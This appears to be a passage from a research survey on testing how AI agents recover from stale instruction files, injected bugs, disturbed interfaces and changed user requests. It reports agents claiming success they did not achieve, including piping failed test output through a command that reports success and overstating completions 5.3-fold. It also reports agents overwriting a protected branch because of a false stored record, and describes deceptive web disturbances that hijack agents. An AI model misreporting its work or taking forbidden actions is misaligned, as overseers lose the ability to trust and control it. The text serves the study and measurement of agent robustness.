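Damage that exists before the first step can give the agent false information from the start, though it doesn't invalidate anything the agent has already read. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied the files that tell coding agents how to build and test a project. They took three real lines that had become outdated when developers moved files: a test command, a code location and a procedure for adding a component. Two models attempted 22 maintenance tasks with the relevant line outdated, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total.

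The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but their tool calls show that the outdated lines in the instruction file still did harm. Agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, and none repaired the file. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran, but agents had often piped the output through a second command that reported success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix tested nothing. The model needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, an increase of a third.

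Sonnet made about as many extra calls when the command was removed as when it was outdated, because without the command it had to work out how to run the tests. The extra calls therefore come as much from not having a correct command as from being given a wrong one. Agents never used the outdated code location, because none of the tasks needed it.

Instruction files are an awkward target for an experiment meant to change only the environment, because the harness loads them into the transcript as instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that, in 40 projects, two agents mostly followed an outdated file when it conflicted with the existing code. With one added sentence giving the code precedence, the agents followed the code in nine out of ten choices. Such an experiment measures which source the agent obeys as well as whether it notices the conflict.

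The same complication arises with beliefs that an agent stores for later tasks. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a record stating that a repository branch is unprotected, although it is now protected. An agent that trusts the record may try to overwrite the branch's history, which the project forbids. They tested 150 coding cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, changing one record and keeping the other records, the workspace and the task the same. In 25 of the cases, the right response was to stop.

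| Target record | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

The wrong record lowered correct outcomes by 42 percentage points, but removing the record lowered them by 35. Most of the lost success therefore came from lacking the right information, while most of the unsafe actions came from having the wrong information. Without the test that removed the record, one would have blamed the false belief for all of the harm.

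In a related comparison, Peng and colleagues told the agent to inspect the workspace and refresh its information. The agent did so in 105 of 150 runs, but only 42.0% of the outcomes were correct.

Only some stored records are worth corrupting. Peng and colleagues call a record decision-critical if changing or removing it, with everything else fixed, changes the agent's proposed action. An experimenter can easily check this by asking the model several times for its next action with each version of the record, without executing any of the proposed actions.

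To test whether repairs last, Peng and colleagues also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, resetting the conversation and workspace between tasks and keeping only the stored records. Agents that started with the correct record completed 91.7% of the later tasks, and those that started with the wrong one completed 1.0%. StateWise, a system that verifies and corrects records before the agent acts, raised the second figure to 92.7%. The reset is useful in any experiment on stored beliefs, because an agent that works around a false record without correcting it will meet it again in the next task. The cases are simple, with one defective record each and simulated developer answers.

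### Damage left by earlier work

Instead of inventing damage, an experimenter can use the mess that an unsuccessful agent left behind. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) applies this idea to Terminal-Bench. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, had gpt-4o-mini attempt the tasks and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then took over. Letta compared three starting conditions:

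| Condition | Environment | Record of the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only | As the failed run left it | None |
| With summary | The same | A summary of the earlier actions |
| With history | The same | All the earlier actions |

The models averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. The damaged environment alone lowered performance substantially, adding the summary lowered it further, and the full history lowered it most. Letta published only this ordering for the three conditions, which doesn't show how much of the 15-point drop came from the environment and how much from the history.

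The first and last conditions share an environment, so the difference between them comes from the history. That difference combines the effect of the errors, which another model made, with the effect of a longer transcript. No condition pairs the failed history with a clean environment, so it is unclear whether the history would do as much harm there.

The drop is probably somewhat too large, because Recovery-Bench contains only tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed, which are likely to be harder than average. If gpt-4o-mini had solved 10% of the original tasks, and all the other models had solved those too, the clean average on the remaining tasks would be about 18% instead of 26.3%. The right baseline is a clean start on only those remaining tasks. This doesn't affect the ordering of the three conditions, since they use the same tasks.

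The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score from a clean start, 34.8%, but came third on Recovery-Bench. GPT-5 came first on Recovery-Bench, though it scored only 20.2% from a clean start. These models are from 2025, and there seems to be no update with newer ones, since Letta's list of research posts up to June 2026 contains no later version. The conference abstract of *Recovery-Bench* gives no separate results for the conditions. *ReTerm* (2026) uses a similar method to train agents. It saves the environment and history of failed terminal attempts, has a teacher model continue from them after a recovery prompt, and keeps roughly 10,000 of the best continuations. These are useful for training but can't be used to measure how often agents recover without prompting.

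*ChainSWE*, in which agents fix a chain of related bugs in one project, includes a baseline with a corrected repository, which Recovery-Bench lacks. Across seven models and three ways of managing long transcripts, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the repository contained the developers' correct fixes for all earlier bugs, and 36.5% when it contained the agents' own earlier fixes. With their own fixes and the earlier conversation, they fixed 36.9%.

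The chains contain a built-in check, because the first bug starts from the same repository in every condition. For GPT-5.5, the shares of bugs fixed in chains of three were:

| Bug | Corrected repository | Own repository | Own repository and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% | 61.9% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% | 37.8% |

The first row shows no meaningful difference, as expected. The first column shows that the later bugs are not inherently harder. GPT-5.5 was also the only model that clearly benefited from the earlier conversation.

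Before using a chain, the researchers applied the correct fixes one after another in a fresh container and confirmed that each bug's tests passed and that no earlier tests broke. They also dropped chains in which a reference model couldn't fix more than half of the bugs when starting from a corrected repository. Without this filter, many failures would have reflected only the difficulty of the bugs.

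"Damage" only partly describes these repositories. Where the researchers could trace a later failure to a single file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. A later test then failed even though the agent had made the right change for that bug. So some of the gap between the conditions reflects requirements nobody had told the agent about. The corrected repository also contains the tests for earlier bugs, which may give the agent extra information.

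ChainSWE is better suited to measuring how much an agent's own errors hurt its later work than to comparing recovery skills, because a careful agent leaves itself a repository in better condition than a careless one does.

### Bugs written by a model

To get many similar bugs whose location is known, an experimenter can have a language model write them. Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025), in *Breakpoint*, did this with OpenAI's o4-mini:

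1. Choose a popular Python project whose tests all pass and take no more than 60 seconds, and select one function.
2. Show o4-mini the function and some relevant tests, and ask for a subtle bug that would be hard to trace. It must not leave comments about the change, alter the function's definition or add unusual text that a search would find.
3. Run the tests on each attempt and return the results, so that o4-mini can revise the bug up to five times.
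4. Keep the bug only if at least five tests that used to pass now fail.
5. Apply it to the project before the tested agent starts.

The failing tests prove that the bug changes the program's behavior, since the model's own description is not a reliable guide to that. Requiring a failing test also excludes bugs that no existing test detects, although these would make good silent faults. Researchers can include such bugs by writing extra tests that expose them and hiding those tests from the agent until grading.

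The method can also inject several bugs at once. When o4-mini wrote bugs into four closely connected functions, the best models repaired none of those projects. With single bugs, finding the right function was a major obstacle. Once they found it, the models fixed the bug in 59% to 92% of cases.

In these tasks, the agent is told that a bug exists and which tests fail because of it, and it has to find the cause. Benchmarks of site reliability engineering (keeping online services running) generally work the same way. One example is ITBench-AA, which the model evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs with IBM. An agent may be excellent at this work and still overlook the same fault while doing something else. In the sales task, "The total looks wrong, find out why" and "Write the total to the report" can use the same damaged file, but only the second instruction tests whether the agent notices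 the damage by itself.

To turn a Breakpoint bug into a recovery test, the experimenter would give the agent an ordinary task that relies on the damaged function, without mentioning the bug. In Breakpoint's scoring, Hariharan and colleagues count a solution as a failure if the agent didn't modify the corrupted function, to stop agents from gaming the tests. But a safe workaround may be acceptable in a recovery experiment, so it is better to record separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it removed the bug.

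### Changes while the agent works

A change made during the run also invalidates what the agent has already read. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* defines this precisely. Suppose the agent read a resource $R$ at step $i$ and received the observation $o_i$. At a later step $j$, that observation is stale if it is still in the transcript $h_j$ but differs from what a new read would return:

$$\text{stale}(o_i,j)\iff o_i\in h_j \ \text{ and }\ o_i\neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

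In the sales task, the experimenter could change the fourth amount from 50 to 70 after the agent has read the file. The correct total becomes 420, and an agent that writes 400 has relied on a stale observation. The order of operations matters:

1. Wait until the log shows that the agent has read the file and that the result is in the transcript.
2. Pause the harness after a complete step, before it sends the next request to the model. If the agent has started background processes, pause them as well.
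3. Record the state of the environment, for example with a copy or a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file.
4. Run a script that checks for the old value, 50, and replaces it with 70.
5. Record the state again and compute the difference. If anything except the fourth amount has changed, discard the run.
6. Resume without telling the agent, unless a notification is part of the experiment.

Clean runs should include the same pause and a script that changes nothing. The experimenter has to save the state at the time, because it can't be rebuilt later from the transcript alone. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) notes that files the agent never opened leave no direct trace in a recorded run. A third record at the end of the run shows whether the agent repaired the damage and what else it altered. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses such differences in state to grade agents.

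Few studies have let another process edit a workspace in the middle of a run. Apart from the clinic appointment that Kadu and colleagues moved, the clearest example is the main experiment in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*. It uses 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset in which each answer requires facts from several documents. The experimenters reversed the usual order by putting a false statement into a document before the run and restoring the original text after the agent had read it. The correct answer at the end was always the dataset's own, so no new grading was necessary. The agents could search, list and read files but could not use a command line.

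| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text throughout | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Text restored, no notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Exact difference shown before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |

The first row shows that the questions weren't the problem. The second row is harder to interpret, because an agent that answered correctly may have reread the file or known the fact from its training. Invented facts, such as the amounts in a sales file, avoid this ambiguity. A notice alone helped surprisingly little, even though the agents could have reread the file with one call.

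Some harnesses have built-in protection against such changes. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), the editing tool stores a hash of each file the agent reads. If the file has changed by the time the agent tries to edit it, the tool refuses the edit and reports both timestamps. An agent that reads the sales file and writes to a separate report would receive no warning, because the tool checks a file only when the agent tries to edit it.

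### Evidence, graders and traces

The easiest way to spoil these experiments is to destroy the only evidence of the correct state. Deleting a sales row can do this, and so can undoing a commit if that also removes the test and documentation describing the correct behavior. Before the run, the experimenter should record where the evidence is and confirm that the agent has permission to access it.

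Damage can also affect the grader. If the grader calculates the expected total from the damaged sales file, it will accept 350 as correct. If it depends on the library that the experimenter broke, it may fail every run, even when the agent found a good workaround. The grader's tests and reference data should therefore stay outside the agent's environment. But if repairing the library is part of the task, the grader still has to examine the agent's installation, because running the tests in a fresh environment would hide an unrepaired fault.

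Traces of the injection can give the agent an unrealistic hint. An agent that lists a folder may see that one file changed a minute ago and all the others last year. In a code repository, an uncommitted bug shows up as soon as the agent checks for recent changes, and the standard command for undoing a commit writes the word "Revert" into the history. If the damage is supposed to be old, it is best to add it before building the whole environment, so that all files get similar timestamps. Resetting one file's modification time afterwards is less reliable, because Linux keeps a separate change time that the reset updates. A change made during the run should keep its new timestamp, because a colleague's edit would have one too.

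Version history can reveal the injected fault, but it can also be the agent's best means of repair. Deleting the history hides the injection but may remove the last correct copy of the file. A better solution is to keep the correct version in an older commit and introduce the bug in a later one that also contains ordinary changes. The agent can then find the cause by comparing versions, as a developer would, but the latest log entry doesn't immediately reveal it.

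## Changing web pages and interfaces during a run

Many agents work through an interface made for people, reading pages, clicking buttons and typing into fields. An experimenter can leave the agent's data intact and disturb only this interface, for example by covering or moving a button. The user's request and the correct outcome stay the same, so the experiment tests whether the agent can still complete the task through the changed interface. The disturbances in this section are meant to be benign, unlike planted instructions and adversarial pop-ups, which test whether the agent resists manipulation.

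### How agents perceive an interface

An agent can receive a web page in up to three forms:

- **Page structure:** the browser's tree of all the elements on the page, also called the DOM. It includes elements that a person can't see.
- **Accessibility tree:** a simplified tree for screen readers, with each element's role and name, such as "button, Save".
- **Screenshot:** the pixels on the screen.

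A change can be visible in one form and absent from another. Suppose the agent in the sales task reads the amounts from a web page, enters the total there and clicks "Save":

| Change | Page structure | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amounts turn white on a white background | Same text, new color | No change | Amounts disappear |
| The button's name for screen readers becomes "Submit" | New attribute | New name | No change |
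| The page gains a hidden copy of the button | Extra button | No change | No change |
| Another program's window covers the button | No change | No change | Button disappears |

The last row applies only if the harness captures the whole screen, because a page screenshot taken through the browser won't show other windows.

The same injection can be severe for one agent and have no effect on another, because agents perceive interfaces differently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *RealGUINoise*. For example, Claude Computer Use receives only screenshots, Browser-Use receives screenshots and the page structure, and OpenManus receives text from its tools but no image, so blurring a page can't directly affect it. Wu and colleagues accept such differences because they want to evaluate complete systems. An experimenter who wants every agent to face the same fault needs a change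 that appears in every form of input the agents use, and should save exactly what each agent received.

### Where to intervene

| Place | Example | What the agent sees | Typical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's response | The sales table arrives with an extra column | The altered page, in every form | A request for a certain address |
| Script in the page | A banner appears over the table | Depends on the change | A visible element, a click or a delay |
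| Agent's action | A click on "Save" never reaches the page | An unchanged page | A certain action, or chance |
| Other windows | A text editor opens in front of the browser | A new window in the screenshot, but the same page structure | A certain step |

The experimenter can rewrite the server's response using a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the browser and the server. The browser builds all three forms from the altered response, so they match. If the proxy alters every response, the change persists after a reload. This method suits changes that should be present when a page opens, but it can't alter an open page until the page requests something new.

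Browser automation software can run a script each time a page loads, and the script can wait until the sales table is visible before it adds the banner. Reloading the page erases the script's variables, so the script will add the banner again unless the harness keeps its own record of the injection. The experimenter should decide in advance whether a reload clears the fault or brings it back.

The harness can withhold a click from the browser, or a script in the page can intercept the click and discard it. The page looks the same in both cases, but the tool result may differ. If the harness reports "Clicked Save", the fault is silent and the unchanged page is the only clue. An error message makes the fault explicit. A delayed click can lead the agent to submit the form twice, just as it might repeat a payment that was still processing when the request timed out.

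The experimenter can disturb other windows by running a command on the same machine to open a program, move a window or change the keyboard focus, which determines where typed text goes. If a text editor takes the focus, the agent's next keystrokes may go into the editor even though the field it meant to fill in is still visible.

### Failed clicks, pop-ups and changed rules

*StressWeb* divides each interaction into perception, choice of action and execution, and disturbs each stage in two ways. Its 149 tasks run on ten websites built for the benchmark, once in a clean version and once in each of six altered versions. The agent receives the page's code, the current screenshot and the two before it, and may take up to 100 steps. Scripts check intermediate milestones, such as a correctly completed form, as well as the end result. The averages for eight models, and the steps that people needed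 for the same tasks, were as follows:

| Stage | Version | Checkpoints passed | Steps by agents | Steps by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 53.9% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Perception | Redundant or obscure page code | 49.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Perception | Resized, rotated and shifted elements | 45.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Execution | Actions fail at random | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Execution | Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
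| Choice of action | Some clicks must be double clicks, with a notice | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Choice of action | The same, without a notice | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

(The paper's text gives a clean average of 54.3%, but the eight models' scores average 53.9%.) People passed every checkpoint in every version, so the tasks were still solvable with the disturbances.

In the version with random failures, each click or text entry fails with a probability of 0.35. Someone who repeats failed actions needs $1/(1-0.35)\approx 1.54$ attempts per action on average, which would turn 7.0 steps into 10.8. The people in the study took 10.3 steps, so failures seem to have occurred at about the intended rate.

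The small rise in the agents' average, from 62 to 67 steps, doesn't show that they recovered efficiently. The step limit and runs that ended early hold the average down, and the agents were already wasting steps on the clean sites, where 58.4% of runs contained the same action twice in a row. With random failures, that share rose to 83.2%. Repeating a failed click is the right response, so these repeats could be either recovery or loops.

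The pop-ups vary in wording and in how they respond, and the agent must deal with them before continuing. Their frequency is adjustable, but the paper doesn't report the frequency used. Anyone repeating this condition needs that value as well as the failure probability.

The largest declines came from changing what a click does. In these versions, a single click on certain elements only selects them, and the agent has to double-click to continue. About 96% of runs contained consecutive identical actions, and in one run the agent repeated an action 92 times. Runs averaged 87 and 91 steps against a limit of 100, so many must have run out of steps, and the scores partly reflect that limit. An experimenter copying this design should check that the harness offers a double click.

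As in Li's tests of duplicate writes, agents overstated their success. In the worst case, they claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they had.

### A simulated second user on the desktop

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents OSWorld-Noisy, which disturbs a whole desktop by adding a simulated second user to tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary programs on a virtual machine. For example, while the agent edits a spreadsheet, the second user may write a note in a text editor or browse folders.

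The library contains 153 generators, each of which produces a command that carries out a short disturbance. Of these, 45 imitate another person's work, 99 produce interruptions such as notifications and dialogs, and 9 interfere with the agent's own window by moving, shrinking or partly covering it. All of them follow three rules:

1. The disturbance sends no keystrokes or clicks to a window that it has not itself opened and focused.
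2. It doesn't touch any file or path that the grader uses.
3. The agent can recover from it in a few ordinary actions.

The first rule prevents the second user from doing or undoing the agent's work. It still allows the second user to cover the agent's window, since that sends the window no input. The second rule keeps the correct answer and the evidence for it intact. The agent can still cause damage if it misses a change of focus and types into the wrong window. That damage is a legitimate test result, but repairing it could take more than a few actions. The third rule therefore applies only to the disturbance, not to what the agent does in response.

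During evaluation, each task receives one disturbance at a fixed step, the same for every model. The disturbance comes after the setup steps and early enough to leave the model enough steps to recover. Zhou and colleagues reserve 24 disturbance generators for evaluation, so a model trained with the other 129 faces unfamiliar disturbances.

The disturbances had a small measured effect. The model UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 22.7% of the 300 tasks without disturbances and 20.3% with them, a difference of seven tasks. After training on successful clean runs, it solved 30.3% without disturbances and 28.3% with them. When the training also included runs with disturbances, it solved 29.0% in both conditions.

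The test was likely to show only a small difference, because the untrained model solved just 2.3% of 214 tasks even on a clean desktop, so a disturbance could hardly lower its score on them. On the other 86 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues had chosen because the model sometimes solved them, its score fell from 73.3% to 66.3%.

They also count a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving the task is

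$$1-(1-p)^8$$

Suppose a disturbance lowers $p$, the agent's success rate per attempt, from 30% to 20%. That is a drop of a third, but the agent's chance of solving the task over repeated attempts falls only from 94% to 83%. Experimenters who want to measure recovery should report the success rate per attempt.

### Disturbances in saved pages and phone apps

Wu and colleagues built disturbances into the web pages and apps that agents use. For 172 web tasks, they saved copies of pages from sites such as Wikipedia and Amazon, removed the security settings that would block added scripts, and inserted code for each disturbance. A local server then delivered either the clean or the altered copy. For 35 phone tasks, they changed the source code of five Android apps and compiled separate clean and altered versions. They count 42 types of disturbance, although their appendix gives totals of 39 for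 the web and 7 for phones.

Each of the seven agents attempted its tasks three times in each condition, with at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 graded the runs, and in a pilot study it agreed with people on success in 94% of cases. The relative loss is the fall in the share of solved tasks, divided by the share on the clean version:

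| Kind of disturbance | Examples | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Cookie banner, tiny text, blurred page | 16.0% |
| Behavioral | Menus that open only on hovering, sideways scrolling | 23.1% |
| Logical | Regional dialect | 26.7% |
| Temporal | Slow loading, sudden redirect, incoming call | 35.3% |

Losses for individual types of disturbance range from almost none to 100%, and incoming calls and notifications on phones are among those at 100%. These extremes are uncertain because seven phone disturbances share 35 tasks, or about five each if the tasks are divided evenly.

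All the agents did worse with disturbances. Self-Operating Computer, the best web agent, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents both solved 40.0% of their tasks in the clean version, but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E solved 25.7% and AppAgent solved 8.6%, a difference of only six tasks.

When the disturbance was visual, the agents that click on screen coordinates lost relatively little, while several that select elements from a list lost more. The selection method may not be the cause, because the agents also differ in what they perceive, how they plan, what they remember and how they carry out actions. Claude Computer Use also runs on Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues therefore call these associations "exploratory rather than causal". A causal test would keep the agent and the model the same and vary one feature. For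 instance, the harness in *StressWeb* can supply the page's code along with the screenshots or leave it out.

Wu and colleagues also compare the steps of each disturbed run with those of a clean run. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the number of steps in the clean run. Even when both runs succeeded, the result averaged 0.81. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, which comparing clean runs with each other would measure.

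Some of the disturbances, such as a fake search bar and an invisible layer that intercepts clicks, are not clearly benign. Some of these send the agent to a page with the words "you are hijacked", which counts as unsafe. The share of runs that Claude Computer Use completed without an unsafe action or consequence fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. This drop reflects both trouble handling ordinary interruptions and susceptibility to deception, so a study of recovery should report the two separately.

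### Abnormal screenshots and paired replays

Researchers can also test agents without a working interface. Wu and colleagues describe *GUI-Robust* (2025) as a dataset of static examples covering seven types of real interface anomalies. In such a test, a model might see a screenshot of an unexpected login window and have to choose the next action. Every model gets the same image, and the test is easy to repeat. But the chosen action isn't carried out, so the test can't show whether the window would close, whether the agent would notice if it didn't, or whether the agent would return to the task.

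A live episode can show all of this, but agents reach the disturbance by different routes, and some tasks are harder than others even when nothing goes wrong. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difference in difficulty with paired replays. Its benchmark, InterfereBench, has 1,160 groups of runs in 34 phone apps. Each group consists of a clean run and two replays of the same task, each with a different type of disturbance, such as a pop-up or a black screen. Fixed random seeds determine where the disturbances occur.

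Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks in both conditions:

| | Disturbed run succeeds | Disturbed run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 45 | 25 |
| Clean run fails | 5 | 25 |

The success rate falls from 70% to 50%. If the two conditions used different tasks, the standard error of this difference would be about 6.8 percentage points. With pairs it is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{25+5-\frac{(25-5)^2}{100}}\approx 5.1 \text{ points}$$

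because the difficulty of a task affects both of its runs. The five tasks that the agent solved only with the disturbance are also informative. A pop-up is unlikely to have helped, so they suggest that some of the 25 losses come from ordinary variation too.

With detailed instructions, UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 74.5% of clean cases on InterfereBench and 45.0% of disturbed ones. Kang and colleagues' PrecogUI fell only from 79.2% to 68.4%. PrecogUI predicts how the screen will change after an action, and its developers trained the predictor partly on InterfereBench. They kept the test runs separate, but these had the same types of disturbance as the training runs, so PrecogUI's advantage may be smaller with new types. OSWorld-Noisy avoids this problem by reserving generators for testing.

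### Changes between observation and click

Most agents act on a screenshot or a list of elements from several seconds earlier, so they can't adjust immediately when a button moves, as a person can. Suppose the sales page shows a "Save" button. While the model is choosing its next action, a banner loads and pushes everything down, putting "Clear" where "Save" was. The agent clicks there and deletes the total. It chose correctly from what it saw, and it can still recover by checking the page afterwards.

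An experimenter can produce this situation on purpose by changing the page after the model returns an action but before the harness executes it. To avoid the situation, the harness should change the page after an action finishes and before taking the next screenshot.

Timing a disturbance by the clock gives less control over where in a step it occurs. If a model takes eight seconds to respond, and the harness takes two seconds to execute the action and take a new screenshot, a change at a random moment falls between observation and action 80% of the time. For a model that responds in two seconds, the figure is 50%. The slower model would get the harder fault more often under the same injection settings. Triggering changes by step count, as OSWorld-Noisy does, avoids this bias if the change always occurs at the same point within the step.

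Caches can prevent an injection from reaching the agent. A browser may reuse a stored, unaltered copy of a page instead of requesting it again through the proxy that injects the fault. A clean run that reuses the browser from a faulted run may also display the altered page. Each run should therefore start with a fresh browser profile. The "back" button needs a separate check, because the browser may restore the previous page from memory, including any changes a script made to it.

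Some harnesses, such as Browser-Use, number the elements on a page so that the model can answer "click 7". PrecogUI also uses such numbers in preference to coordinates. If a new banner adds two buttons at the top of the page, "Save" may change from 7 to 9. If the harness renumbers the elements just before it executes "click 7", it will click the wrong one. The injected fault then exposes a defect in the harness instead of testing how the agent copes with a banner.

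To prevent this, the harness can save the list that the model saw and look up the chosen number in it. If the element no longer exists, the harness should report that instead of clicking whatever now has the same number. Old numbers in the transcript can still mislead the model, so the experimenter can run a placebo injection that adds two ordinary links at the top of the page without covering anything. If this alone lowers performance, the banner is not the only cause of the drop.

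## Changing or interrupting the user's instructions

A user may change a request while the agent is working on it. In the sales task, for example, the user asks the agent to leave out the fourth row. Such a change is a disturbance but not an error, because it changes the goal without damaging anything the agent relies on. The agent may have to undo correct work, and the grader's new end state has to specify both what the agent must change and what it must preserve.

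Other interruptions leave the original request in force. Four cases need different graders and test different abilities:

| Case | Example | Correct end state |
|---|---|---|
| Changed request | "Leave out the fourth row" | The report contains 350 |
| Inserted side task | "First tell me how many rows the file has" | The user has the answer, and the report contains 400 |
| Stop and restart | "Stop", and later "Continue" | The report contains 400 |
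| Handover | A fresh agent receives the unfinished task | The report contains 400 |

*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between modifying a task and suspending it. Its simulated robots carry out a more urgent task and then resume the old one from wherever they now are. An agent that mistakes a side task for a replacement never finishes the original task. If it instead mistakes a modification for a side task, it may change a number from 400 to 350 as instructed and then change it back when it resumes the old task.

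Restarting a model without its transcript amounts to a handover, even if the model is the same, because a model acts only on its transcript.

### InterruptBench

*When Users Change Their Mind* introduces InterruptBench, which tests changed requests on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. These tasks involve five websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. Claude Opus 4.5 worked backwards from each original request, writing an altered opening request and a later message that restores the original meaning. For the sales task, the results might look like this:

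| Type | Opening request | Later message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "Add up the amounts in the sales file" | "Write the total to the report" |
| Revision | "Write the total of the expenses file to the report" | "Sorry, I meant the sales file" |
| Retraction | "Write the total of all sales over 100 euros to the report" | "Include the smaller ones too" |

Working backwards keeps the benchmark's existing checks valid, so nobody has to write a new grader. The instructions to Opus also required every message to sound natural and to change the correct answer. The researchers reviewed all the messages by hand.

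To time the message, the researchers first run the agent on the opening request alone and count its actions. They then replay that run and insert the message 60% of the way through. If the first run took ten actions, the message arrives after the sixth.

Automatic checks compare the agent's answer, the page it ends on or the state of the website with what the original request called for. If $\tau_i$ is the number of actions that the agent needs after the message to complete task $i$, the success rate within $k$ actions is

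$$SR(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\tau_i\le k]$$

For the six models tested, this rate rose quickly up to about ten actions and then levelled off. The researchers also ran each task without the later message but graded it against the full request. Adding up their counts for all six models gives 990 pairs of runs for each type of message:

| Type of message | Correct without the message | Correct with the message |
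|---|---|---|
| Addition | 10.6% | 36.0% |
| Revision | 2.7% | 33.6% |
| Retraction | 20.5% | 34.2% |

In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user supplied a different starting point. The agent left the old one in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. An agent can thus acknowledge a change in its messages without applying it in the environment.

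InterruptBench provides less evidence about undoing finished work, because its messages are designed to add information without invalidating earlier progress. Each message supplied something the task needed, so scores rose with more interruptions. In a version with several messages, Opus 4.5 solved 5% of the tasks with no messages and 42% with three.

The effect of timing is uncertain. Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the tasks when the message arrived 20% of the way through, and 55% to 57% when it arrived later. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears to do worse when the message arrives later, but its published results at the last three positions are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's on all five websites. These figures are probably a copying error, because Haiku's success rate at the default position is 28% here but 37% to 38% in the main results.

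### When the changed part had not yet been done

An agent may score well after a change by luck. An agent that ignored every retraction would still have passed about a fifth of the retraction tasks, although each message was supposed to be necessary. Suppose the user first excludes refunds from the sales total and then includes them again. If the file contains no refunds, the total is 400 either way. Running every task without the later message, as InterruptBench does, exposes such tasks so that the experimenter can remove them.

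Luck can also come from timing. The request to leave out the fourth row requires more work the later it arrives:

| The message arrives after the agent has | State of the report | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Empty | Add three amounts and write 350 |
| Written the total | Contains 400 | Recalculate and replace 400 |
| Emailed the report to a manager | Contains 400, as does the manager's copy | Replace 400 and send a correction |

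An agent that has only read the file can succeed without undoing anything. Let $d$ be the share of runs in which the agent had already done the part that changes, $a$ its success rate when it had not, and $b$ its success rate when it had. The overall score is

$$(1-d)\,a+d\,b$$

Suppose two agents both have $a=95\%$ and $b=50\%$, and the message always arrives after the fourth action. The slower agent has written its total by then in 20% of runs and scores 86%. The faster one has done so in 80% of runs and scores 59%. The two handle each situation equally well, but their overall scores make the slower agent look much more adaptable, so the experimenter should report $a$ and $b$ separately.

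Sending the message 60% of the way through each agent's run doesn't fully solve this, because agents do the same work at different points. *DynaRev* therefore waits for a particular stage of the task. The harness can also inspect the work before it sends the message. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), it checks whether the agent's code already meets the next requirement to decide whether the user still needs to ask for it.

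Some agents finish before the message arrives. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts such a run as a success in its main score if the work was correct. A second measure excludes these runs and gives the share of successful unchanged runs that still succeed after a change. The second measure is better evidence of adaptation because an agent that finished early never had to adapt.

### The final instruction from the start

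InterruptBench has no runs in which the agent receives the complete request at the start, so we can't tell how many failures the interruption caused and how many would have happened anyway.

Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, uses three matched runs to separate the two in tests of robots. In one run nothing changes, in another the change is in place before the affected instruction begins, and in the third it arrives while the robot is moving. Applied to a changed request, let $Y_o$ be the success rate with the original request throughout, $Y_f$ the rate with the final request from the start, and $Y_m$ the rate when the request changes midway. Then

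$$Y_m-Y_o=\underbrace{(Y_f-Y_o)}_{\text{a different task}}+\underbrace{(Y_m-Y_f)}_{\text{changing midway}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs with the original request, 80% when given the new request from the start, and 60% when the request changes partway through. The new request's greater difficulty then accounts for 10 points of the loss, and the change partway through accounts for 20. Huang and colleagues compare changed runs only with runs that keep the original conditions. GPT-6 Astra fell from 67.4% to 24.8% across their 12 kinds of change, which include altered code and tools as well as revised goals. Some of that fall may be because the updated tasks were harder.

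If the run has a fixed step limit, an agent that receives the final request late has fewer steps left to carry it out, which also contributes to the measured effect of changing the request midway. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) avoids this by giving its robots 300 new steps after every change.

Changing a request also lengthens the conversation, which could itself lower performance. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested this on 125 tasks such as programming and database queries. In the dialogues where the request changed, the user added, replaced and withdrew requirements before asking for the answer.

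| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Final request in a single message | 0.778 |
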